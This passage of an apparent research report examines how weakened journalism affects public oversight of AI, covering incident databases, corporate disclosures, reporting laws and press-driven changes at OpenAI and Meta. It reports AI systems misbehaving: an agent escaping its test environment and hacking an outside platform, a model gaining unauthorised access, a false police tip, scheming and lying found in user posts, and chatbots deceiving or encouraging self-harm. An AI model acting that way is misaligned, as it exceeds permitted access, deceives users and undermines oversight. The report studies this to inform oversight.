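AI could also make the detection problem worse. Heese and colleagues' study used violations recorded by 44 agencies that were already enforcing rules on safety, pollution and other matters. A tenant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that the landlord used one, and may have no agency to complain to. If the local newspaper doesn't investigate, there may be no complaint or penalty for researchers to count, and a study like theirs would find no effect.

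None of these studies measured how often local newspapers report on AI, so the size of the loss is unknown. Researchers could measure it by collecting records that exist regardless of press coverage, such as contracts for face-recognition software and building permits for data centres. They could then check what share led to original local reporting, and whether that share fell after a newspaper closed or cut staff. If the share was already low, there was little monitoring to lose.

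Specialist reporters can't easily fill this gap. The 50 that donors could fund in the earlier example could probably cover the frontier developers well. But the United States has more than 3,100 counties, so each reporter would have to watch more than 60 of them to cover local uses of AI.

Developers could still escape some scrutiny when local reporting disappears. Heese and colleagues point out that national newspapers rely on local ones for credible information about local misconduct. Suppose the same face-recognition system leads to wrongful arrests in five cities. A national reporter who reads about all five can ask whether the developer's software is at fault. If only one city still has a newspaper that covers the police, the arrest there looks like one department's mistake.

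## How far public records of AI harm depend on news reports

Three public databases hold most of what outsiders can look up about harm caused by AI: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. All three get most of their entries from the news. If newsrooms report less, the databases will miss incidents, and so will the people who use them to oversee AI.

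### How the databases find incidents

The AIID relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a harm or near-harm involving AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article they happened to read rather than searching for incidents. Some submissions are court filings, academic papers or social media posts, but most are news articles.

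AIM uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the commercial service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. AIM currently uses only news, but the OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions.

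The AIAAIC repository works much like the AIID, with public submissions and human editors. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both as drawing mainly on news and trade media.

At least 68% of the AI incidents in one merged dataset came from news articles. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three databases, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in AIM, so they came from news articles alone. The share can be higher for particular subjects. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from AIM. They also considered court filings and regulators' announcements, but credit every incident in the final collection to one of the three databases.

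### Six points at which an incident can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters. Suppose a landlord's screening software confuses an applicant with someone who has a criminal record, and the landlord turns the applicant down. The case reaches a database only if it passes all six:

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. The applicant knows about the refusal but may assume that somebody else offered more rent.
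2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI was responsible. The landlord's letter may not mention any software.
3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive, such as the letter or the software company's log of the false match.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. For AIM, Event Registry must cover the outlet. For the AIID, a contributor must come across the article.
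6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

A weaker press matters most at disclosure, because the applicant may find no reporter to contact, and at capture, because a database can't pick up an article that was never written. It also matters at attribution, because a rejected applicant sees only one refusal, while a reporter who hears from ten applicants may discover that the same software screened them all. Recording depends mainly on the landlord and the software company, and scope depends mainly on the people who run the database.

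Because losses multiply across the six filters, modest losses at two of them can remove a quarter of the record. Suppose, using invented rates, that 70% of incidents pass each filter, so about 12% pass all six. If a weaker press lowered the rate to 60% at disclosure and capture, only 8.6% would pass all six, which is 27% fewer.

Dramatic incidents are more likely to be reported. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A newspaper that had lost half its staff would probably still cover that incident.

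Several outlets often cover the same incident, so a record of it can survive if one of them drops the story. In March 2025, the AIID held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, or about five each, though some incidents had only one and others had dozens. If every outlet independently dropped one story in five, an incident with one report would have a 20% chance of going unrecorded, compared with 0.03% for an incident with five. But outlets aren't independent, and if four of the five articles repeat what the first one found, losing the newsroom that broke the story removes all five.

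### How a steady count can hide rising harm

Reporting propensity is the probability that an incident is noticed and publicly recorded. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and 10% reach a database, adding 100 entries. The next year, incidents rise by 25% to 1,250, but newsroom cuts lower reporting propensity to 8%, so the database again gains 100 entries.

A 20% fall would be large compared with the earlier middle estimate, in which answer engines reduce newsroom staff by about 2%. If the likelihood that an incident is reported fell by the same proportion, the database would gain 98 entries instead of 100, a difference too small to distinguish from other changes in the count.

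One of those reasons is how much people use AI. In a case study of Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues separate the amount of use from the harm per use. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
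| Individual cases left in AIM after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

By these estimates, the harmful share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%, while database entries rose six- to tenfold. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. Even so, the databases clearly contain only a tiny, unrepresentative part of this harm.

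Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods. But if the press is shrinking, the bias changes between the periods and no longer cancels out.

AIM's totals are hard to interpret. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards in mid-2026 and about 19,660 in early December, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Some of these are not events in which AI harmed anyone. On December 4 it added two entries about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which both attributed to fears that AI would break the currency's encryption. The next day it added warnings about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6 and from an investor. It also tends to record an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event. If a weaker press published fewer follow-ups, the count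 could therefore fall even if every incident were still recorded. Comparisons with earlier years are also uncertain, because the OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries.

The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share allows for the general growth in AI coverage, but it would mislead if publishers cut investigations and kept rewriting product announcements, because incidents would then become a smaller share of AI news even if harm stayed the same. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, also uses shares. It sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks the media attention each receives, finding that some are gaining coverage relative to others, some are losing it and some come and go.

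Researchers could estimate how likely an incident is to be reported in the news by using capture–recapture, a method epidemiologists use to count cases missing from their records. Suppose news reports cover 200 incidents of some kind, court filings cover 100, and 40 are in both. The news then covered 40% of the incidents in the court filings. If it covered the same share of all incidents, there were 500 in total. Repeating this every year would show whether the 40% was falling. The method assumes that a lawsuit doesn't make news coverage more likely, but it often does, so 40% would be too high and 500 too low. A change over time could still be informative.

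### Which harms the news leaves out

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and if it harms individual English speakers who have the means to complain. Slow harm spread over many people is least likely to be recorded. They give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) add in *Scheming in the wild* that technical failures in which nobody dies rarely make the news.

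Reporters' interests also affect which kinds of AI appear most dangerous. Time magazine reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In a review of recent entries, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in reporting. It also notes that reporting in languages other than English is especially valuable because many scams exploit locally trusted people or institutions.

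A weaker press would probably make these biases worse. A shocking chatbot reply can spread on social media without a reporter, but somebody has to spend weeks comparing postcodes to expose the credit-scoring model. If newsrooms stopped doing such investigations, scams and shocking replies would make up a larger share of the record even if they were no more common than before.

### What companies tell investors

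Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the merged incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check both the filings in force when the incident began and the company's next filing.

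| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

This test is lenient because a general warning counts as disclosure even if the company never mentions the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

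The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. One bad chatbot reply doesn't matter to Alphabet's investors, so there is no reason to expect it in a filing. Companies sometimes acknowledge incidents elsewhere, but not often. Richards and colleagues found that developers or deployers had officially responded to only 5.8% of the incidents added to the AIID since it began collecting such responses. Victims, courts and regulators also bring incidents to light, so the public doesn't owe all of the other 98% to journalists.

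The comparison also can't reveal incidents that companies disclosed but the press missed, because the researchers started from databases built mainly on news. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not registered with the SEC, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Disclosure has improved. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But investors mostly learn only that a type of harm is possible. Of the 845 incidents in the table's top row, 45% were followed by no change in the relevant passage, and another 44% only by changes that added nothing about the risk.

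### Mandatory reports that the public can't read

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make overseers less dependent on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones as narrow:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
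| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier AI that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

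Confidential reports can still inform a regulator, which weakens the claim that overseers need journalists, but they do not reach voters, investors or outside researchers. Publication may also change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

Public records of AI harm can be kept without relying on news reports, as they are for self-driving cars in the US. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required certain companies to report crashes, and the reports are public. Reports of crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Most of these crashes damaged property but injured no one.

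The laws on frontier developers had an early test in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. OpenAI had opposed that law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

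OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

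In these cases, the developers reported the incidents themselves, so regulators did not have to wait for a journalist to uncover them. But the developers may have had little choice, because a hacked organisation can go public on its own. If something goes wrong entirely inside a developer's systems, there is no outside victim to complain, so outsiders depend on reporting rules, the developer's willingness to disclose the problem, or an insider who talks to a regulator or reporter.

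### Court filings and users' own posts

Lawsuits can produce detailed evidence without the press, and the AIID already accepts court filings. But somebody has to know that AI caused the harm and be able to afford to sue, which rules out most victims of the credit-scoring model. Companies can also settle before the evidence comes out, and a filing that nobody reads adds little to public knowledge. Many of the AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm were news stories about lawsuits, so facts already in court records entered the database because a reporter wrote about them. If the OECD adds court rulings directly, as it plans to, AIM will depend less on reporters for cases like these once a court has ruled.

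Users' posts are a newer source. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, as screenshots or links to the original chat. After scoring the evidence and removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions or lying to users.

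The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months. To check whether people were just paying more attention, Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted posts that discussed scheming, which rose 1.7-fold. If that shows how much more likely people became to report incidents, the incidents themselves still rose about 2.9-fold. Some of this rise could reflect growing use of AI agents, because more use produces more incidents even if the rate of misbehaviour stays the same.

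This method can be much faster than the databases, where an incident may take weeks or months to appear, and it finds technical failures that newspapers ignore. But it has its own biases, partly because Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X in part for its many users who work with AI. A programmer whose agent deletes files knows what happened and where to complain, but a tenant rejected by an AI system has no transcript to post. Users also can't see how a developer tests its models or what it leaves out of a safety report. Posts could therefore replace some reporting on how AI products behave, but very little reporting on developers' conduct.

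### Who relies on the databases

The laws above set their own definitions and don't depend on the databases' counts. Officials rely on the databases more as evidence. The OECD built AIM to inform policy, even though it called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". It also used those incidents to help develop an official standard, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), a template meant to make reports comparable across countries. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes AIM as a "reality check" on whether the framework and its definitions work in practice. That check could easily miss problems in how the framework records slow, diffuse harms that seldom reach the news.

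Mengesha and colleagues conclude that monitoring of AI harm currently relies on raw counts from news-based databases. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST. Many of the 42 people they interviewed, who work on AI risk in government, business and research, said they kept up through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In some financial companies, compliance teams shared news links informally. These people would lose information if reporting declined, whether or not they used a database.

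Newspapers also use the databases. In February 2026, the Guardian reported on the AI Incident Database's analysis of deepfake fraud, which was based largely on news articles. An overseer who reads about a trend in the newspaper and then finds it in the database may not have two independent sources.

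## How journalism has changed the conduct of AI developers

Reporting has led AI developers to change their rules within days more than once. The three cases below, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, are well known partly because the companies responded, so they can't show how often reporting has that effect. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed independent assessments of AI systems by academics, journalists, regulators and others. Only some led to the accountability the assessors sought, and consequences such as a product recall or a new company policy were fairly uncommon.

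### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper saw the agreement. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it even barred people from acknowledging that it existed. Regulators and researchers were unlikely to ask about an agreement they had never heard of, and the employees who could have told them had a lot of money at stake.

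Vox (2024) published Piper's first story on May 17. OpenAI had given Piper a statement about equity that people close to the company took to be a change in policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality". About a day after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the provision on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the wording, and added, "i did not know this was happening".

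Former employees then gave Piper company documents that made this denial harder to believe. In a second story, Vox published a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 for the company that handled the equity. OpenAI said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and free former employees from it, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*. The promise to former employees did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

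Kwon told staff that OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so the company might have changed the agreements without Vox's reporting. But people close to the company still believed the threat was in force when Piper contacted them. The former employees supplied the facts, and Piper's main contribution was to publish documents that readers could use to check what the executives had said.

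The release may also have made it easier for others to speak. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and might have spoken up without the release.

### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the story. The rules, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

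A second story that day was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had told him that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. His family gave Reuters the chat transcripts to warn others.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Anyone with an account could have discovered this by testing the chatbots, but testing couldn't show whether they were malfunctioning or doing what Meta allowed. The internal rules did. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that he had covered Meta for six years and had begun the chatbot project at a previous employer. A newsroom that cut a reporter with that experience couldn't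 quickly hire an equivalent.

Meta confirmed that it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, from Senator Markey's office, states that Meta revised the rules only when the Reuters report made them public, but Meta removed the passages before publication. The change therefore did not require anyone to read the article, although Meta presumably acted because it expected many people to read it.

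The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. He demanded every version of the rules and the names of those who had approved them (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). By September, he was also demanding documents from other AI companies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Meanwhile, 44 state attorneys general had called for stronger protections for children, and Meta had announced stricter training for chatbots that talk to teenagers (BABL AI, *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*).

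It's harder to credit Reuters with what happened later. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. The FTC's (2025) announcement doesn't mention Reuters, and a mother in Florida had already sued another of the seven, Character.AI, over her son's suicide. In October Meta announced new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether, saying it was building a better version. The Associated Press's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that Meta was due in court the following week.

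Outsiders also couldn't check how much the chatbots had changed. Meta declined to share the revised rules and admitted that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. It left in place other passages that Reuters had asked about, and its chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

Deleting a few paragraphs costs a company almost nothing, but Horwitz's later stories on fraudulent advertising, which the Pulitzer Prizes also reproduced, suggest that companies need more than embarrassment to make expensive changes. According to a 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided that they would do more to vet advertisers only if regulators were about to act, though Meta denies that this is its policy. In Taiwan, Meta began verifying all advertisers after its staff calculated that the fines for refusing would exceed its total profits there.

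The same documents show why regulators may still need reporters. Some regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public ad library. Meta's staff learned to run the same searches first and delete what they found, so a regulator who relied on the library would have underestimated the problem.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the police. The company's leaders decided against it and banned the account. OpenAI's policy was to alert police only about an immediate risk of serious physical harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff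 debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

The Wall Street Journal first reported this debate, citing people familiar with the matter, as Fox News' *OpenAI didn't contact police despite employees flagging mass shooter's concerning chatbot interactions* notes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that by February 26, OpenAI was saying its revised rules would have sent the messages to the police, and that it promised further steps to satisfy the Canadian government. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

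The Journal's influence is harder to isolate than Vox's or Reuters's. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, so investigators could have learned about the account without news coverage. They might not have learned that employees had wanted to raise the alarm, at least until a lawsuit or public inquiry. But the massacre would have put OpenAI under pressure whatever the Journal published, and some of the rule changes may have come before its story. The new rules also aren't clearly better, since with a lower threshold for calling the police, OpenAI will report more people who were writing fiction or venting.

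### What came to light without a reporter

Developers sometimes disclose embarrassing facts themselves. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which revealed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The press reported the disclosure and added that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

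Later that month, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. A reporter would have needed a leak to learn that, and expertise to interpret it.

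Social media users can also start the process. In May 2024, Google's new AI summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, traditional outlets spread the story further, and Google adjusted the feature (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*).

| Case | Who had the facts first | What the press did | Without a reporter |
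|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Current and former staff | Found them | OpenAI might have fixed them quietly, and later |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Meta's staff and contractors | Found them | The rules would probably have stayed secret for longer |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's staff | Found the internal debate | Police could still have learned of the account |
| Glue on pizza | Users of Google | Amplified a viral post | Google would probably have noticed anyway |
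| Claude's unintended actions | Anthropic | Relayed a disclosure | Readers of Anthropic's report would still have known |
| METR's review | METR and Anthropic | Relayed it at most | METR would still have published |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun these events. In the three cases where reporters found the facts, the company had kept quiet and insiders were willing to talk. Voluntary disclosure or an evaluation the company had agreed to was unlikely to reveal those facts. The insiders could have gone to a regulator instead, but a regulator would have needed legal power over exit agreements or chatbot rules to act on the information, while a newspaper only had to find it newsworthy.

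### Why companies fear bad press

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 named publicity, specifically the fear of bad press, as a major motive.

The interviews suggest how fear of bad press affects companies. Six people said a list of other companies' public failures helped when they asked colleagues for support, and a few mentioned the AI Incident Database. A story about one company can therefore affect companies that no reporter has investigated. Another participant said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely. Even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may contain something more embarrassing than the original story. Good press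 mattered much less. The only notable example was an ethics award that one organisation then felt it had to live up to.

Fear of the press can also make companies more secretive. One participant's employer worked on responsible AI but avoided talking about it, or doing anything visible, in case critics found fault with it. This secrecy is a drawback because it leaves outsiders with less information about what companies do.

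The unanimous result may not apply directly to OpenAI or Meta. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, social media posts and referrals, so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to take part. They asked what had worked in the past, a question likely to produce examples of success. Most participants worked in industries such as finance, entertainment and electronics, and only one worked in social media. By "responsible AI" the researchers mainly meant fairness, ethics and bias, not the dangers of the most capable models.

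A stronger motive can also outweigh a real one. Several participants said that the arrival of generative AI had raised awareness of its harms but had increased their company's eagerness to release products even more. That was in 2023, and competition between developers has intensified since.

### When bad publicity is enough to make safety pay

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether the press could keep AI products safe without government help. In each round, one user meets one developer. The developer has already chosen to make a safe product or an unsafe one, and safety costs extra. The user then decides whether to adopt it. Users lose more from adopting an unsafe product than they gain from adopting a safe one. Developers benefit whenever a user adopts their product.

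Users can't see for themselves whether a product is safe. Some always adopt it and some never do. Others follow a good news outlet, which investigates developers and is usually right but costs money, and the rest follow a bad outlet, which is free but only guesses. Over time, users and developers copy whoever is doing better.

The Correia da Fonseca and colleagues formulas imply a simple condition for safe development to pay:

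g(2q − 1)b > c

Here g is the share of users who follow the good outlet, q is the probability that it judges a developer correctly, b is what a developer earns from each adoption, and c is the extra cost of safety. In one of their examples, q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. Of the users who follow the good outlet, 90% adopt a safe product but only 10% adopt an unsafe one. Before the extra cost of safety, a safe product therefore earns the developer 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4) more per follower than an unsafe one. All other users behave the same whether the product is safe or not, so they give the developer no reason to spend anything on safety. Safe development pays if more than 31% of users follow the good outlet.

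The next table shows what happens if the outlet becomes less accurate, perhaps because it has lost staff. The last column uses the assumed values from the same example, in which users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for the outlet's reports.

| Accuracy of the good outlet | Share of users who must follow it for safety to pay | Following it is users' best choice when this share of developers is safe |
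|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 30% to 88% |
| 80% | 42% | 44% to 82% |
| 70% | 63% | 56% to 75% |
| 60% | Impossible | 66% to 67% |

The costs of safety and of investigating matter as much as an outlet's accuracy. With a 90% accurate outlet, doubling the cost of safety to 0.2 would raise the required share of users from 31% to 63%. In simulations, cooperation broke down once the cost of safety rose above about 0.25, or the cost of investigating above about 0.35. Consistent with this, Meta quickly deleted some paragraphs but resisted verifying its advertisers.

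The last column also shows why safety never becomes permanent in this model. Once nearly all developers are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then do well, users get hurt, and the good outlet becomes worth paying for again. If too few developers are safe at the start, users avoid AI altogether, and no developer has a reason to improve. The researchers tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended this way. Small populations in which people occasionally tried a new strategy at random regularly escaped this outcome.

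The model assumes that the good outlet always exists and that its users pay for its investigations, so it leaves out the possibility that answer engines could bankrupt the outlet. If an answer engine passed on the outlet's findings for free, following them would be users' best choice when anywhere from 18% to 95% of developers were safe, and publicity would discipline developers more effectively. But this would only work if somebody still paid for the investigations.

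The only punishment developers face in the model is losing users, which doesn't fit the cases above very well. OpenAI's exit agreements harmed its employees, not people who used ChatGPT. Meta faced senators and state attorneys general, and its executives may have worried more about them than about losing users. The researchers also acknowledge that the model excludes harm to people who don't use the product, such as those who suffer from a biased decision. It also excludes biased outlets and users who follow several outlets at once.

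### More coverage of AI from weaker newsrooms

Falling traffic to news sites hasn't kept the public from worrying about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, after publishers had lost much of their search traffic over two years, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites several studies that found news coverage of AI has also grown sharply in recent years. If weaker newsrooms were already neglecting AI, you would expect less coverage and less concern.

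But people can worry about AI without knowing what any particular developer has done. They may have lost work to it, used a chatbot that alarmed them, or heard a warning from an executive. A senator who wants to question Meta needs something more specific, such as the title of an internal document and the names of the people who approved it. Coverage of AI can also grow without an increase in original reporting.

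The press covers some AI risks more than others. Allaham and colleagues examined 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Outlets paid most attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks, and less to risks from the way people interact with AI systems, such as the one involved in Wongbandue's death in 2025. A related study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that societal risks ranked first and existential risks fifth out of six categories. The researchers couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so both studies probably missed many investigations.

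The outlets that broke the three stories may also be less exposed to answer engines than most. Reuters sells its reporting to other news organisations and the Wall Street Journal relies heavily on subscribers, so neither needs readers to arrive from Google to fund an investigation. Vox is probably more exposed than the other two because it depends more on advertising. If answer engines mainly harm outlets that rely on search, some of the most productive reporting on developers could survive, even as many other publishers cut jobs.

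Donors could fund some of the rest, but their money would bring its own bias. They often have strong views about which of AI's dangers matter, so a newsroom that depends on them may find it easier to fund a story about human extinction than one about software that landlords use to screen tenants, or the reverse.

### Publishers paid by the companies they cover

Licensing deals give some publishers a financial interest in the companies their reporters investigate. Knowing that a contract is up for renewal next year may influence an editor's decisions, even if the company makes no threats.

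The Tumbler Ridge story is evidence that licensing deals with AI companies don't always stop a newsroom from reporting critically on them. The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, already had its deal with OpenAI when the Journal published the story, one of the most damaging about the company. But the deal brought in only a tiny share of News Corp's revenue, and the Journal's reputation is worth far more. A small publisher that got a tenth of its income from one AI company would have more to lose by publishing such a story.

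A published story also can't show which stories editors never assigned. Researchers could look for a conflict of interest by comparing how much original reporting a newsroom does on the company that pays it and on that company's rivals, before and after the licensing deal. If coverage of the rivals kept growing while coverage of the paying company stalled, the licence would be a likely reason. Researchers would have to allow for real differences in news, because the company may have behaved better after signing.

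The older ways of paying for news create conflicts too. Local newspapers have long depended on advertisers they should be watching, and a publisher that is suing an AI company has a reason to make it look bad. Payments from AI companies differ mainly because only a few companies can afford to license news on a large scale, whereas advertising revenue usually comes from many businesses. If licences replaced advertising, more of a newsroom's income would come from the companies its AI reporters most need to investigate.

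### Asking an AI company's product about the company

Google, OpenAI and Meta all run services that answer questions about the news, including news about themselves. Someone who wants to know why OpenAI apologised to a Canadian town may well ask ChatGPT. Even if every sentence in the answer were true, it could leave out that some employees had wanted to call the police.

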